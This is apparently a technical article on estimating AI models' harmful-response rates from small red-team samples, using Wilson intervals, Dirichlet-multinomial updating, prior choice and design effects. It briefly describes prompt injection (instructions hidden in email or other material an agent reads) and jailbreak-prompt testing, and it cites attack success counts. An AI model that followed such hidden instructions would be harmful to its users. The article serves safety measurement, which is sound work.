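# Estimating harmful-response rates from few red-team tests: Dirichlet-multinomial updating and the reuse of earlier results as pseudo-counts

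## What a red-team evaluation counts, and why the counts are small

Red-teaming an AI model means sending it requests it should refuse and recording what it does. Developers do this before they release a model and publish the results as rates, such as the share of requests about illegal drugs that the model refused. Each rate is an estimate from a sample of hundreds of prompts, but users will send millions, so the useful quantity is how often the model would give a harmful answer across all requests of that kind.

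Harmful answers have become rare, which makes their rate hard to estimate. Forty prompts may produce two or three of them, or none. The Dirichlet-multinomial model, a standard tool of Bayesian statistics, turns such counts into a probability distribution over the true rate. It also lets an analyst add the results of earlier tests as though they were extra observations. Whether this is justified depends on what the tests counted.

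### How a round works

A round is one evaluation campaign on one model version, with one set of prompts and one grader. The testers sort their prompts into harm categories, such as illegal substances or child safety, and send each prompt to the model. The grader, a person or another model, gives every response exactly one outcome: refused, partly harmful or fully harmful. A category's harmful-response rate is the probability that a response to a prompt in that category is graded partly or fully harmful. This rate is defined only for a particular model, prompt distribution, grader and group of settings.

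Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 documents a large round of this kind. A system card is the report on testing that a developer publishes alongside a model. The two names refer to one underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic sent the model single prompts in seven languages across 16 harm categories, which it calls policy areas. It reported the harmless response rate, the share of prompts where the response did not facilitate the requested harm. One minus that share estimates the harmful-response rate.

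Across all areas and languages, the harmless rate was 94.67% (± 0.73%) on the API, which other companies' software uses, with no system prompt. The rate was 99.53% (± 0.08%) on claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer product, where a system prompt with safety instructions precedes every conversation. The same model weights therefore had harmful-response rates of about 5.3% and 0.5%, depending on the settings.

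The counts depend as much on the grader. In one exchange, the model declined to name an injection dose and then described in detail how to make an injection safer. Many responses in the illegal-substances area followed this pattern, and some discouraged drug use, but Anthropic's deliberately conservative grading flagged them for their procedural detail. A harmless rate alone cannot distinguish such responses from full compliance, but a scheme with a "partly harmful" grade can.

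Anthropic also tests whole conversations. Its policy experts write a user persona with goals and tactics, a Claude model plays that user, and a grader checks the conversation against a rubric specific to the risk area. Because the rubrics differ, Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) warns against comparing scores across categories.

The model already has a successor. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated November 9. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the new system card two days later in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, and the card again has sections on harmlessness and prompt injection. A new round every couple of months is now normal, so old counts accumulate quickly.

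### Where the numbers run out

Sixteen areas in seven languages make 112 combinations, so 5,000 prompts spread evenly would give each combination about 45. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that results from different sub-tasks do not come from one common distribution, so an analyst has to treat each sub-task separately, using its own sample size rather than the total.

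Elaborate tests are smaller still, because people have to build them. Anthropic used 112 tasks to test whether the model would misuse a computer, and 61 malicious prompts, each run ten times, to test its coding agent. A new suite on influence operations has sixteen scenarios with ten conversations each. For conversations about suicide and self-harm, the card reports appropriate responses 60% (± 14%) of the time on the API. Roughly 50 independent conversations would produce a margin that wide.

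A red-team evaluation can run thousands of tests and record only a few harmful responses. Prompt injection attacks hide instructions in material an AI agent reads while it works, such as an email. In a benchmark of these attacks run by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded in 4 of the 5,471 runs that Fable 5.1 handled itself. When a safety classifier blocked a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, took over, and attackers succeeded in 1 of its 1,653 runs. Anthropic correctly calls the two rates, 0.07% and 0.06%, comparable, but one more success against Opus 4.8 would have doubled its rate.

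### The textbook margin at zero

The usual margin of error for a proportion rests on the central limit theorem, the result that averages of many independent observations follow a bell-shaped normal distribution. Write x for the number of harmful responses, n for the number of tests and p̂ = x/n for the observed rate. The 95% interval is then

p̂ ± 1.96 × √( p̂(1 − p̂) / n ).

The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the observed rate and the true one. The formula uses the observed rate p̂ because the true rate is unknown. This fails when x is zero, because p̂ and the standard error are then also zero and the interval shrinks to a single point.

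Anthropic's tables contain many such points. On single child-safety prompts sent through the API, Opus 5, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 all have a harmless rate of "100%" with no margin of error. Fable 5.1 has a rate of 99.90% (± 0.15%), a range that extends to 100.05%. If that margin comes from the textbook formula and the tests were independent, it implies about two harmful responses in somewhat under 2,000 tests. A reader who takes these figures literally would conclude that Fable 5.1's rate is uncertain and the other three rates are known exactly.

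The suicide and self-harm scores show how a result listed without a margin of error can mislead. In July, before a routine update to its evaluations, Anthropic listed the older Fable 5 at 96% (± 6%) on claude.ai. In September it listed the same model on the same product at 100%, with no margin. With about 50 conversations, 96% means two failures and 100% means none, so the September score doesn't show that the model will never fail.

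The interval overshoots 100% just as systematically. A condition given by Bowyer and colleagues implies that it passes the end of the scale whenever x, the number of harmful responses, is below 3.84n/(n + 3.84), where n is the number of tests. In any category with 14 or more tests, this always happens with one, two or three harmful responses, however large n is.

They also tested several kinds of interval by simulation. They drew 100 true success rates, evenly spread between 0 and 1, and for each rate generated 200 artificial evaluations at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. For each of the 80,000 evaluations, they computed the intervals and checked whether each contained the true rate. The share that did is called coverage, and it should be 95% for a 95% interval. At 100 questions, the textbook interval had coverage of 92.5%. Intervals from the bootstrap, which resamples the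 observed data many times, also fell short. Wilson's interval and a simple Bayesian interval had coverage close to their nominal levels.

The 2.5-point shortfall comes from simulated rates spread over the whole scale, and it is much larger for rates close to zero, which are typical in red-teaming. Take a category with a true harmful-response rate of 1% and 100 tests. The chance of seeing no harmful response is 0.99^100, or 37%. When that happens, the textbook interval contains only zero and misses the true rate, so its coverage is about 63%. Wilson's interval covers the true rate 92% of the time in this case, which is still a little short.

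### Wilson's interval and the rule of three

Edwin Wilson's interval, from 1927, repairs the substitution. For each candidate rate p it computes the standard error that p itself would imply, and it keeps every p that lies within 1.96 of those standard errors of the observed rate. Solving the resulting quadratic, with z = 1.96, gives

( p̂ + z²/2n ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n ).

The midpoint of the 95% Wilson interval is the harmful-response rate after adding about four imaginary tests, half of them harmful. When no responses are harmful, the interval runs from zero to z²/(n + z²), so it still has a sensible width.

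Anthropic's election-integrity test illustrates the difference because the card gives the number of harmful prompts, 300. Mythos 5.1 scored 99.67% (± 0.66%), which is one failure, and Mythos 5 scored 100%. The table gives 95% intervals for the harmful-response rate on that test and for the attackers' success rate in the prompt-injection runs.

| Result | Textbook interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
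| Elections, Mythos 5.1: 1 in 300 | −0.32% to 0.99% | 0.06% to 1.86% |
| Elections, Mythos 5: 0 in 300 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 1.26% |
| Injection, Fable 5.1: 4 in 5,471 | 0.00% to 0.14% | 0.03% to 0.19% |
| Injection, Opus 4.8 as fallback: 1 in 1,653 | −0.06% to 0.18% | 0.01% to 0.34% |

The Wilson intervals for the two election results overlap almost entirely, so the test is only weak evidence that Mythos 5.1 is worse than Mythos 5. For the fallback runs, the upper end of the range is about thirty times the lower end.

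When no test produces a harmful response, an upper bound on the harmful-response rate can be calculated by hand. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent tests all come back harmless is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is close to 3/n. This result is called the rule of three: after 0 harmful responses in n tests, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n. Any rate above the bound would have produced at least one harmful response more than 95% of the time.

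Mythos 5's clean election result therefore gives an upper bound of about 1% on its harmful-response rate for that kind of prompt. (The Wilson interval's upper limit is higher, at 1.26%, mainly because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% error rate at the upper end.) Fifty clean conversations about self-harm give a bound of 6%, and forty clean tests give 7.5%. The 7.5% bound is weak for a category where the developer hopes for one failure in many thousands.

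### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Suppose an earlier round had 400 tests in one harm category, with 388 refusals, 8 partly harmful responses and 4 fully harmful ones. The observed harmful-response rate was 3%, with a Wilson interval of 1.7% to 5.2%. A new round has 40 tests, with 36 refusals, 2 partly harmful responses and 2 fully harmful ones. The observed rate is 10%, with an interval of 4.0% to 23.1%. The model may have become worse, or the increase may be due to chance.

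Bayesian statistics assigns a probability distribution to the unknown rate. The prior is the distribution before anyone sees the new counts. The likelihood is the probability of the observed counts under each possible rate. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood at every rate, then rescaling so that the total is 1, gives the posterior, which is the distribution given the new counts.

A simplified example with only two possible rates, 3% and 10%, shows how the updating works. Four harmful responses in 40 tests have a probability of 2.5% if the rate is 3%, and 20.6% if it is 10%. These two probabilities are the likelihoods, and they favor the higher rate by about eight to one. An analyst who initially considered the two rates equally likely ends with a posterior probability of 89% for the 10% rate. With the same data, an analyst who initially favored the 3% rate by nine to one ends with 48%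 for the 10% rate.

The rate can take any value between 0 and 1, so the posterior is a curve. A 95% credible interval is a range that holds 95% of the probability under that curve. People often mistake confidence intervals for credible intervals, as Bowyer and colleagues note. A 95% confidence interval, such as Wilson's, comes from a method whose intervals would contain the true rate in 95% of repeated evaluations. A credible interval gives a probability for the rate itself, but its reliability depends on the prior.

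They chose a uniform prior for their own intervals, which treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, so that the benchmark results alone would determine the error bars. They grant that an informative prior can make the bars tighter, but object that the best results require true prior information, which is usually unavailable or unreliable, and that an arbitrary prior introduces bias.

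But a developer with 400 graded responses from the last round in the same harm category has substantial prior information. Without it, the interval from this round's 40 tests runs from 4% to 23%, which is too wide for most decisions. Using it means assuming that the earlier responses are still relevant to the present rate, even though the developer has since changed the model and perhaps the prompts and the grader. The developer therefore has to decide whether to use the earlier tests and, if so, how much each should count.

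## The Dirichlet-multinomial update, step by step

The Dirichlet distribution is a probability distribution over sets of shares that sum to 1. Its parameters behave like counts, so an analyst can give earlier tests a weight and add them to new ones. Hayden and Armitage (2025), in *Straightforward Bayesian A/B testing with Dirichlet posteriors*, explain the distribution with a holiday budget of £1,000 for accommodation, flights and excursions. The traveler doesn't yet know the three amounts, but they must add up to £1,000. Each draw from a Dirichlet is one way of dividing the whole budget.

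### One Dirichlet for each harm category

In red-teaming, the shares are the probabilities of the outcomes within one harm category. Write θ₁ for the probability that a response is a refusal, θ₂ for partly harmful and θ₃ for fully harmful. The grader gives every response exactly one outcome, so the three probabilities sum to 1 and a Dirichlet fits. (Responses that nobody can grade, such as ones cut off by a server error, need an outcome of their own or a rule that removes them before the count.)

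The harmful-response rates of different harm categories don't have to add up to a fixed total. A model can respond harmfully to 5% of requests about illegal substances and 5% of those about child safety, or to 40% of each. Each category therefore needs its own Dirichlet distribution.

A single Dirichlet over the harm categories is the wrong model for harmful-response rates, because it describes how the harmful responses are divided among the categories, which depends on how many prompts each one received. Suppose the testers send 400 prompts about illegal substances and 40 about child safety, and the true rate is 5% in both. They should expect about 20 harmful responses in the first category and 2 in the second. The single Dirichlet would assign roughly 91% of the harmful responses to illegal substances, although the model is equally unsafe in both areas. With 400 child-safety prompts, that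 share would fall to 50% with no change in the model. These shares are meaningful when someone wants to know which kinds of harm users encounter most and the prompts are a random sample of real traffic, which red-team prompts rarely are.

### Multiplying the prior by the likelihood

A Dirichlet over three outcomes has three parameters, α₁, α₂ and α₃, all greater than zero. Write A for their sum. The density at a particular set of probabilities is

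f(θ₁, θ₂, θ₃) = Γ(A) / ( Γ(α₁) Γ(α₂) Γ(α₃) ) × θ₁^(α₁ − 1) × θ₂^(α₂ − 1) × θ₃^(α₃ − 1).

Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For a whole number k, Γ(k) = (k − 1)!. The fraction in front only makes the total probability equal to 1. The three powers determine the distribution's shape, and a larger α₁ moves it toward higher refusal rates.

Now suppose that n tests give x₁ refusals, x₂ partly harmful responses and x₃ fully harmful ones. If the tests are independent and share the same outcome probabilities, these counts have the multinomial likelihood

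n! / ( x₁! x₂! x₃! ) × θ₁^x₁ × θ₂^x₂ × θ₃^x₃.

The prior and the likelihood are both products of powers of the same three quantities, so multiplying them adds the exponents. The exponent of θ₁ becomes α₁ + x₁ − 1, and the other two change in the same way. The factorials do not involve θ and disappear when the result is rescaled. The posterior is therefore another Dirichlet:

Dir(α₁ + x₁, α₂ + x₂, α₃ + x₃).

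Statisticians call a prior with this property conjugate. Conjugacy reduces Bayesian updating to addition, which is why the α's are called pseudo-counts. In the formula, a prior parameter of 2 has the same effect as two observed responses.

The new round in the running example had 36 refusals, 2 partly harmful responses and 2 fully harmful ones. Adding these counts to a starting prior of one half per outcome gives the posterior Dir(36.5, 2.5, 2.5), whose parameters sum to 41.5.

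### The mean and the spread

The posterior mean of each probability is its parameter divided by the total, (αₖ + xₖ) / (A + n). This is 2.5/41.5, or 6.0%, for both partly harmful and fully harmful responses. The mean harmful-response rate is therefore 5/41.5, or 12.0%, compared with the 10% that the testers observed (4 harmful responses in 40).

The extra two points come from the prior. Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, a tutorial on inference from categorical data, writes the posterior mean as a weighted average:

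posterior mean = A/(A + n) × prior mean + n/(A + n) × observed share.

Here A is 1.5 and n is 40, so the prior has a weight of 3.6%, but its mean harmful-response rate is two thirds because two of the three outcomes are harmful. The posterior mean is 3.6% of 66.7% plus 96.4% of 10%, which is 12.0%. A weak prior can move an estimate noticeably if its mean is far from the observed rate.

For any outcome or group of outcomes with posterior mean m, the variance is m(1 − m) / (A + n + 1). The standard deviation is 5.0 percentage points for the harmful-response rate and 3.6 points for the fully harmful rate. It shrinks with the square root of the total count, so halving it takes about four times as many tests.

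The same parameters give the mean and variance of a severity score. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, derive both for any set of weights on the outcomes. If a refusal scores 0, a partly harmful response 0.5 and a fully harmful one 1, the running example has a mean score of 0.090 with a standard deviation of 0.040. The weights are judgments about how bad each outcome is, so they can't be estimated from test results.

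### From three outcomes to one rate

Merging two outcomes of a Dirichlet adds their parameters and leaves a Dirichlet with one outcome fewer. With only two outcomes left, harmful and refused, the Dirichlet is the same thing as a beta distribution, the standard distribution for a single probability. The harmful-response rate therefore has the posterior

Beta(α₂ + α₃ + x₂ + x₃, α₁ + x₁),

which is Beta(5, 36.5) in the running example. Any statistics package can compute its quantiles. Cutting off 2.5% of the probability at each end gives a 95% credible interval from 4.1% to 23.4%, nearly the same as the Wilson interval of 4.0% to 23.1%. The beta distribution also answers questions about thresholds directly. The posterior probability that the rate is above 5% is 95%, and the probability that it is above 10% is 62%.

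Analysts can merge the three outcomes into two before or after the update and get the same beta distribution, as long as they merge the pseudo-counts along with the counts. If they choose a new prior after merging, they get a different answer.

### Updating in batches

Suppose the first 10 of the 40 tests were all refusals, and the last 30 contained all four harmful responses. The posterior after the first batch is Dir(10.5, 0.5, 0.5). Using this as the prior for the second batch, with counts of 26, 2 and 2, gives Dir(36.5, 2.5, 2.5), the same posterior as before. Splitting the 40 tests into any batches, in any order, gives the same result because the order in which the counts are added doesn't matter.

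Testers can therefore look at the results after every response and stop when they like, and the formula for the posterior stays the same. The p-value from a significance test, by contrast, can depend on the stopping rule. Bernard takes eight successes and two failures and tests whether the success rate is at most one half. The p-value ranges from 1.1% to 5.5%, depending on the stopping rule and the convention for counting extreme results, so these choices can determine whether the hypothesis is rejected at the usual 5% level. The coverage of a credible interval also depends on the stopping rule.

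Because the update ignores the order of the results, it also cannot detect a change partway through testing. Four harmful responses at the end of a round might mean that the testers had found a better attack, or that someone had updated the model under test halfway through, but the posterior is the same as if the four had been spread evenly across the round. The Dirichlet-multinomial model assumes that one fixed set of probabilities produced every count, and the update does not check that assumption.

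### Predicting the next batch

A developer may want to know how many harmful responses to expect in another 40 tests under the same conditions. Using the posterior mean as though it were the true rate would leave out the uncertainty about the rate. The correct prediction averages the multinomial over the whole posterior, and this average is the Dirichlet-multinomial distribution that gives the model its name. Write ν₁, ν₂ and ν₃ for the posterior parameters and T for their sum. The probability of counts y₁, y₂ and y₃ in the next m tests is

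m! Γ(T) / Γ(m + T) × the product over the three outcomes of Γ(yₖ + νₖ) / ( yₖ! Γ(νₖ) ).

The probability of no harmful responses in 40 tests can also be calculated one test at a time. The chance that the next response is a refusal is 36.5/41.5. If it is, the refusal count and the total each go up by one, so the chance for the following response is 37.5/42.5. Multiplying 40 such fractions, the last of them 75.5/80.5, gives 2.8%. A fixed harmful-response rate of 12.0% would give 0.6%. The expected number of harmful responses is 4.8 either way, but its standard deviation is 2.9 under the Dirichlet-multinomial and 2.1 at the fixed rate.

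This matters when the developer compares rounds. If a batch with four harmful responses were followed by a batch of 40 with none, the result would be fairly surprising, but less surprising than it would seem if the developer calculated its probability from a single assumed rate.

### Choosing the starting prior

The pseudo-counts must be chosen before the first round. Bernard lists four standard proposals, each of which gives every outcome the same pseudo-count. Bayes and Laplace used 1, which makes the density uniform over all possible sets of probabilities. Jeffreys used 1/2, and Haldane used 0. Perks used 1/K, where K is the number of outcomes, so the pseudo-counts always sum to 1.

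Papers on language-model evaluation differ in their choice of prior. Bowyer and colleagues used a uniform prior on a single success rate, and Hariri and colleagues use 1 per outcome by default. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the Jeffreys prior, one half for each of two outcomes, when comparing sampling strategies. Hayden and Armitage use 1/K and call it uniform, which is a reason to report a prior's numbers and not just its name.

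Haldane's prior is not a proper probability distribution because its density does not have a finite total, though it can seem the most neutral choice because it adds nothing to the data. The posterior is also improper until every outcome has occurred at least once. Bernard calls this prior "too data-glued" because, after a single observation, it essentially treats that outcome as certain to recur. Small positive pseudo-counts give a proper prior but behave in much the same way. With 0.001 per outcome and 40 clean tests, the posterior mean of the harmful-response rate is about 1 in 20,000, which is far lower than 40 tests can justify.

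The table shows the update for the new round under several starting priors. In the last two rows, the analyst merges partly and fully harmful responses before choosing the prior.

| Starting pseudo-counts | Prior mean of harmful rate | Posterior mean | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes, 1 each | 66.7% | 14.0% | 5.4% to 25.6% |
| Three outcomes, ½ each | 66.7% | 12.0% | 4.1% to 23.4% |
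| Three outcomes, 0.001 each | 66.7% | 10.0% | 2.9% to 20.9% |
| Two outcomes, 1 each | 50% | 11.9% | 4.1% to 23.1% |
| Two outcomes, ½ each | 50% | 11.0% | 3.5% to 22.0% |

With four harmful responses in 40 tests, the choice of prior moves the mean by up to four percentage points, which is small compared with intervals nearly 20 points wide. With 12 harmful responses in 400 tests, adding a pseudo-count of one half per outcome moves the estimate only from 3.0% to 3.2%. The choice matters far more when there are very few tests. Kher and colleagues ran 100 harmful prompts through a model and estimated how many of them it would refuse more than 95% of the time. With two responses per prompt, the average error differed by about 65 prompts between the best and the worst of five symmetric priors.

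### Two thirds on harm

A prior with equal pseudo-counts is neutral only among the outcomes as the grader defines them. If two of three outcomes count as harmful, a pseudo-count of one half on each outcome implies a Beta(1, 0.5) prior for the harmful-response rate. This prior gives a 71% chance that the model responds harmfully more than half the time and only a 2.5% chance that its rate is below 5%, which is implausible for a safety-trained model. The uniform prior, with a pseudo-count of one on each outcome, is worse, at 75% and 0.25% respectively.

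The bias grows when a developer refines the grading scale. Suppose the grader now distinguishes ten levels of harm instead of two, and the analyst keeps a pseudo-count of one half per outcome. The same 4 harmful responses in 40 tests then give a posterior mean of 9/45.5, or 19.8%, up from 12.0%, although the model and its responses are the same. Perks's prior limits the bias by holding the total pseudo-count at 1, but its mean harmful-response rate still rises with the number of harm levels.

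If the grading scale is known, the analyst can fix this by first choosing a prior for the harmful-response rate, say one half each for harmful and refused, and then dividing the harmful half among the grades. With pseudo-counts of ½ for refused and ¼ for each of two harmful grades, the posterior mean is 11.0%, and it stays the same however many harmful grades there are. A prior mean well below 50% would be more realistic still, but the analyst would have to justify the number.

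One half per outcome is a tolerable starting point because it errs toward caution and its effect is easy to state. It adds one imaginary harmful response and half an imaginary refusal.

### Walley's reply

The statistician Peter Walley considered this dependence on the list of outcomes a defect of the whole approach. In the paper that introduced the imprecise Dirichlet model, Walley (1996) imagines someone drawing from a closed bag of colored marbles without knowing which colors are possible. The probability of drawing red shouldn't depend on whether the list of outcomes is "red, other" or "red, blue, green, other". No symmetric prior with positive pseudo-counts meets this condition. *Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2007) reports Walley's proof that anyone who treats outcomes symmetrically and ignores how they are subdivided can coherently say only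 that each probability lies between 0 and 1.

Taken literally, that option makes learning impossible, because it admits every prior, including ones that no realistic amount of data could overturn. Walley's model is a compromise. It fixes the total number of pseudo-counts, s, and uses every Dirichlet with that total at once, from those that put nearly all of s on harm to those that put nearly none there. Updating each of them gives a range for the posterior mean. After a harmful responses in n tests, the range runs

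from a / (n + s) to (a + s) / (n + s).

The range does not depend on the number of possible outcomes. It runs from 0 to 1 before any tests, and its width after n tests is s/(n + s). Bernard recommends s = 1 or s = 2. In Walley's example, six draws produce one red marble. With s = 2, Lee's worked example for a software package gives a range of 12.5% to 37.5% for the probability that the next marble is red.

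For the new round in the running example, the mean ranges from 9.8% to 12.2% with s = 1 and from 9.5% to 14.3% with s = 2. These ranges do not include the uncertainty from testing only 40 responses. With s = 1, the lowest and highest limits of the 95% credible intervals across the whole set are 2.8% and 23.7%. This range is slightly wider than any interval in the table that uses one half per outcome.

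Walley's argument is strongest where the outcomes are unknown in advance. A red team knows its grading scale before it starts and usually knows that harmful responses are rare, so complete ignorance describes its position poorly. His model is more useful as a check on a chosen prior. If the decision would change within the range for s = 2, it depends too much on the starting prior, and the category needs more tests. The analyst still has to choose s, but that is one number instead of a pseudo-count for every grade.

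### The update in language-model evaluation

Hariri and colleagues use this update to evaluate language models. They run each model several times on every question, grade each answer on a scale with any number of levels, give every question its own Dirichlet, and average over the questions. They mainly criticize Pass@k, a common score that estimates the chance of at least one correct answer in k attempts.

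They tested the method on four mathematics competitions, with up to 80 attempts per question, and measured how many attempts it took for a ranking of 11 models to settle into its final order. On two of the competitions, the Bayesian ranking took about 44 and 27 attempts on average, compared with about 70 and 49 for the best version of Pass@k. On a third, AIME 2025, even the Bayesian ranking often did not settle within 80 attempts.

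Hariri and colleagues prove that, with a uniform prior and equal numbers of attempts, their ranking is always identical to a ranking by plain average score, so the speed is not really due to the prior. The Dirichlet adds a measure of uncertainty. In a simulation with 30 questions, they compared two models with true accuracies of 60.8% and 62.1%. After 80 attempts per question, the better model came out ahead only 84% of the time, and it took about 200 attempts to reach 95%.

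The equivalence no longer holds when the models have different numbers of tests, as harm categories often do. Suppose one category has no harmful responses in 10 tests and another has 2 in 100. The raw rates are 0% and 2%, but with a pseudo-count of one half per outcome, the posterior means are 8.7% and 3.0%. The category with no harmful responses has the higher estimate because 10 tests provide so little evidence.

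Hariri and colleagues suggest applying their method to responses graded unsafe, borderline or safe, and their formula can include results from an earlier model version as additional counts. They warn that the method cannot correct a biased grader or a badly designed rubric. If the grader flags harmless advice as harmful, more tests will give a more precise estimate of the wrong rate.

Kher and colleagues also model graded responses with a separate Dirichlet for each prompt, and compare this with an ordinal probit model, which takes the order of the grades into account. The Dirichlet does not use the fact that "partly harmful" lies between "refused" and "fully harmful". The ordinal probit model assumes a hidden score with cut-off points between the grades, so one response graded 5 out of 5 also makes a 4 more likely. If this assumption holds, the model can extract more information from a small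 sample.

Their test used two language models as judges to score 100 prompt-response pairs for helpfulness from 1 to 5. They simulated the scores from each judge's own probabilities, so they knew the correct answer, which was the number of pairs the judge would rate 5 more than 75% of the time. When the method chose which pairs to score next, the Dirichlet's 90% credible intervals contained this number in 98% to 100% of runs, so they were somewhat wider than necessary. One judge, Gemma-4-31B, often split its scores between the two ends of the scale. For that judge, the ordinal model's intervals contained the true number in only 13% to 23% of runs.

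Red-team outcomes can easily have the same shape. A model that either refuses outright or complies in full once an attack succeeds will produce many responses at the two ends and few in the middle. The Dirichlet allows for this pattern without adjustment, which is a good reason to accept its somewhat wider intervals.

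## When repeated or similar prompts are counted as independent

The Dirichlet-multinomial update adds one to a count for every graded response. This is correct only if each response is an independent draw from the same outcome probabilities, and red-team tests often don't meet that condition. Testers run one prompt many times, write several paraphrases of one idea, or generate a batch of conversations from one scenario. Responses within such a group tend to be alike, so each adds less information than an independent response would, and the posterior is too narrow.

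Repeating a prompt at temperature 0 is the extreme case, because this setting removes nearly all randomness from a model's output. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, has 225 short scenarios and runs each one 30 times. The 30 runs of a scenario are nearly identical, so counting all 6,750 runs as independent would make the standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

### The design effect

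Score each response 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it is not, and let p be the harmful-response rate. One response then has variance p(1 − p). In a group of m responses, let ρ be the correlation between any two. The variance of the group's total is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, each equal to ρp(1 − p). Dividing by the variance for independent responses, mp(1 − p), gives the design effect:

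1 + (m − 1)ρ.

The effective sample size is the number of responses divided by the design effect.

In Anthropic's influence-operations suite, the ten conversations from each of the 16 scenarios share a persona, goals and tactics, so they are likely to succeed or fail together. If the correlation between outcomes within a scenario (ρ) is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, and the 160 conversations carry about as much information as 29 independent ones. If 16 of the 160 were harmful, the Wilson interval for the harmful-response rate would be 6.3% to 15.6% with a sample size of 160, but 3.4% to 25.9% with the effective sample size of 29.

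The value of 0.5 is an assumption, and measured correlations vary widely. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), a study of errors in an AI agent's own notes, found a correlation of 0.077 in ten runs on each of 36 facts. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of how often chatbots name individual people, found 0.258 with 20 responses per prompt, which reduced 2,400 responses to an effective sample size of 407. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found a median of 0.744 across models on coding problems. The table applies these values to the influence-operations suite.

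| Correlation within scenarios | Design effect | 160 conversations are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 160 |
| 0.077 | 1.7 | 95 |
| 0.258 | 3.3 | 48 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 29 |
| 0.744 | 7.7 | 21 |
| 1 | 10 | 16 |

A developer can estimate ρ from its own results if it keeps the outcomes for each prompt, not just the totals. A category with no harmful responses gives no information about ρ, so the analyst has to assume a value and check how much the answer depends on it.

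### This list of prompts, or all prompts like it

Whether to apply the design effect depends on which rate the developer wants to estimate. A developer may want the average harmful-response rate on exactly these prompts, for instance to check whether an update made the model worse on them, or the rate across the wider population of requests that the prompts represent. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from NIST, the US standards institute. They call performance on a fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance across a broader population of similar questions "generalized accuracy".

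Suppose one influence-operations scenario in eight has a harmful-response rate of 80% and the rest have a rate of zero. The average is 10%. Write B for the variance of the rates between scenarios, which is 0.07 here, and W for the average variance of a single response within a scenario, which is 0.02. With N scenarios and m conversations in each, the variance of the estimated average is

- W / (Nm) for this fixed list, because only the randomness of the responses matters
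- (B + W/m) / N for the wider population, because another set of scenarios would have other rates.

Treating all 160 conversations as independent gives (B + W) / (Nm), which answers neither question.

| Calculation | Standard error |
|---|---|
| This list of 16 scenarios | 1.1 points |
| 160 conversations treated as independent | 2.4 points |
| All scenarios of this kind | 6.7 points |

The middle figure, 2.4 points, is about twice as large as it should be for the fixed list and just over a third of what it should be for the population. The value of ρ is B / (B + W), or 0.78, so the design effect is 8. Multiplying 2.4 points by the square root of 8 gives the 6.7 points in the last row.

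Zhou and colleagues found the same double error in real results. They ran 16 models on 99 programming problems, with two prompt templates and five runs of each combination. The pooled interval was typically 2.05 times too narrow for new problems and 1.96 times too wide for the fixed set. On average, the models passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of problems, so the repeats added little. For the median model, unlimited repeats would have narrowed the interval for new problems by at most 14%. These were coding tests at a low temperature, so the exact figures will not carry over to red-teaming, but a model that consistently refuses some prompts and complies with others will produce the same pattern.

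When estimating the harmful-response rate for a population of requests, adding new prompts reduces the standard error much more than repeating the same ones. In the influence-operations example, one conversation per scenario gives a standard error of 7.5 points, and ten per scenario reduce it only to 6.7. Spreading the same 160 conversations over 160 different scenarios would reduce it to 2.4. The population interval is valid only if the scenarios resemble a random sample of the requests that matter. Red-team prompts are rarely a random sample, and the design effect does not correct for biased selection.

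Published totals sometimes mix counts of prompts with counts of responses. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported four cases in which the model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. As a count of prompts, 4 in 328 gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive responses, and the card does not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. If each flagged prompt had between one and five harmful responses, the observed rate per response could be from 0.24% to 1.2%.

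When two models answer the same prompts, the difficulty of each prompt affects both and largely cancels out of the difference between them. *Who Gets Named* therefore compares models within each prompt. It does not widen the intervals for these comparisons by the design effect, since using the same prompts makes the estimated difference more precise.

### One posterior for each prompt

Kher and colleagues answer the fixed-list question by giving every prompt its own rate. They took 100 harmful prompts from the public set JailbreakBench and sent each one to GPT-4o mini with an instruction to begin the response with a sentence of compliance. Each prompt's rate had a separate beta posterior, starting from the Jeffreys prior. They then drew a rate for every prompt 10,000 times and summarized each set of draws, which gives a posterior for any property of the list, such as the average rate or the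 highest rate.

The model refused 95 of the 100 prompts more than 95% of the time, so its average refusal rate was above 90%. But with probability 0.9, at least one prompt had a refusal rate below 2%, and an attacker who found that prompt would succeed on almost every attempt. A pooled count of refusals can't reveal this because it doesn't record which prompts the failures came from.

They also used the posteriors to choose which prompt to run next, picking the one expected to reduce the uncertainty most. On two benchmarks of AI agents, this took 43% to 44% fewer runs than cycling through the prompts evenly. On JailbreakBench, it took no fewer runs when the goal was to count prompts refused more than 95% of the time, because nearly all the prompts behaved alike. The method returned to two of the prompts so often that the researchers had to generate 200 extra responses for each. Adding up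 all the responses from such a test would overweight those two prompts. Averaging the separate posteriors avoids this by counting each prompt once.

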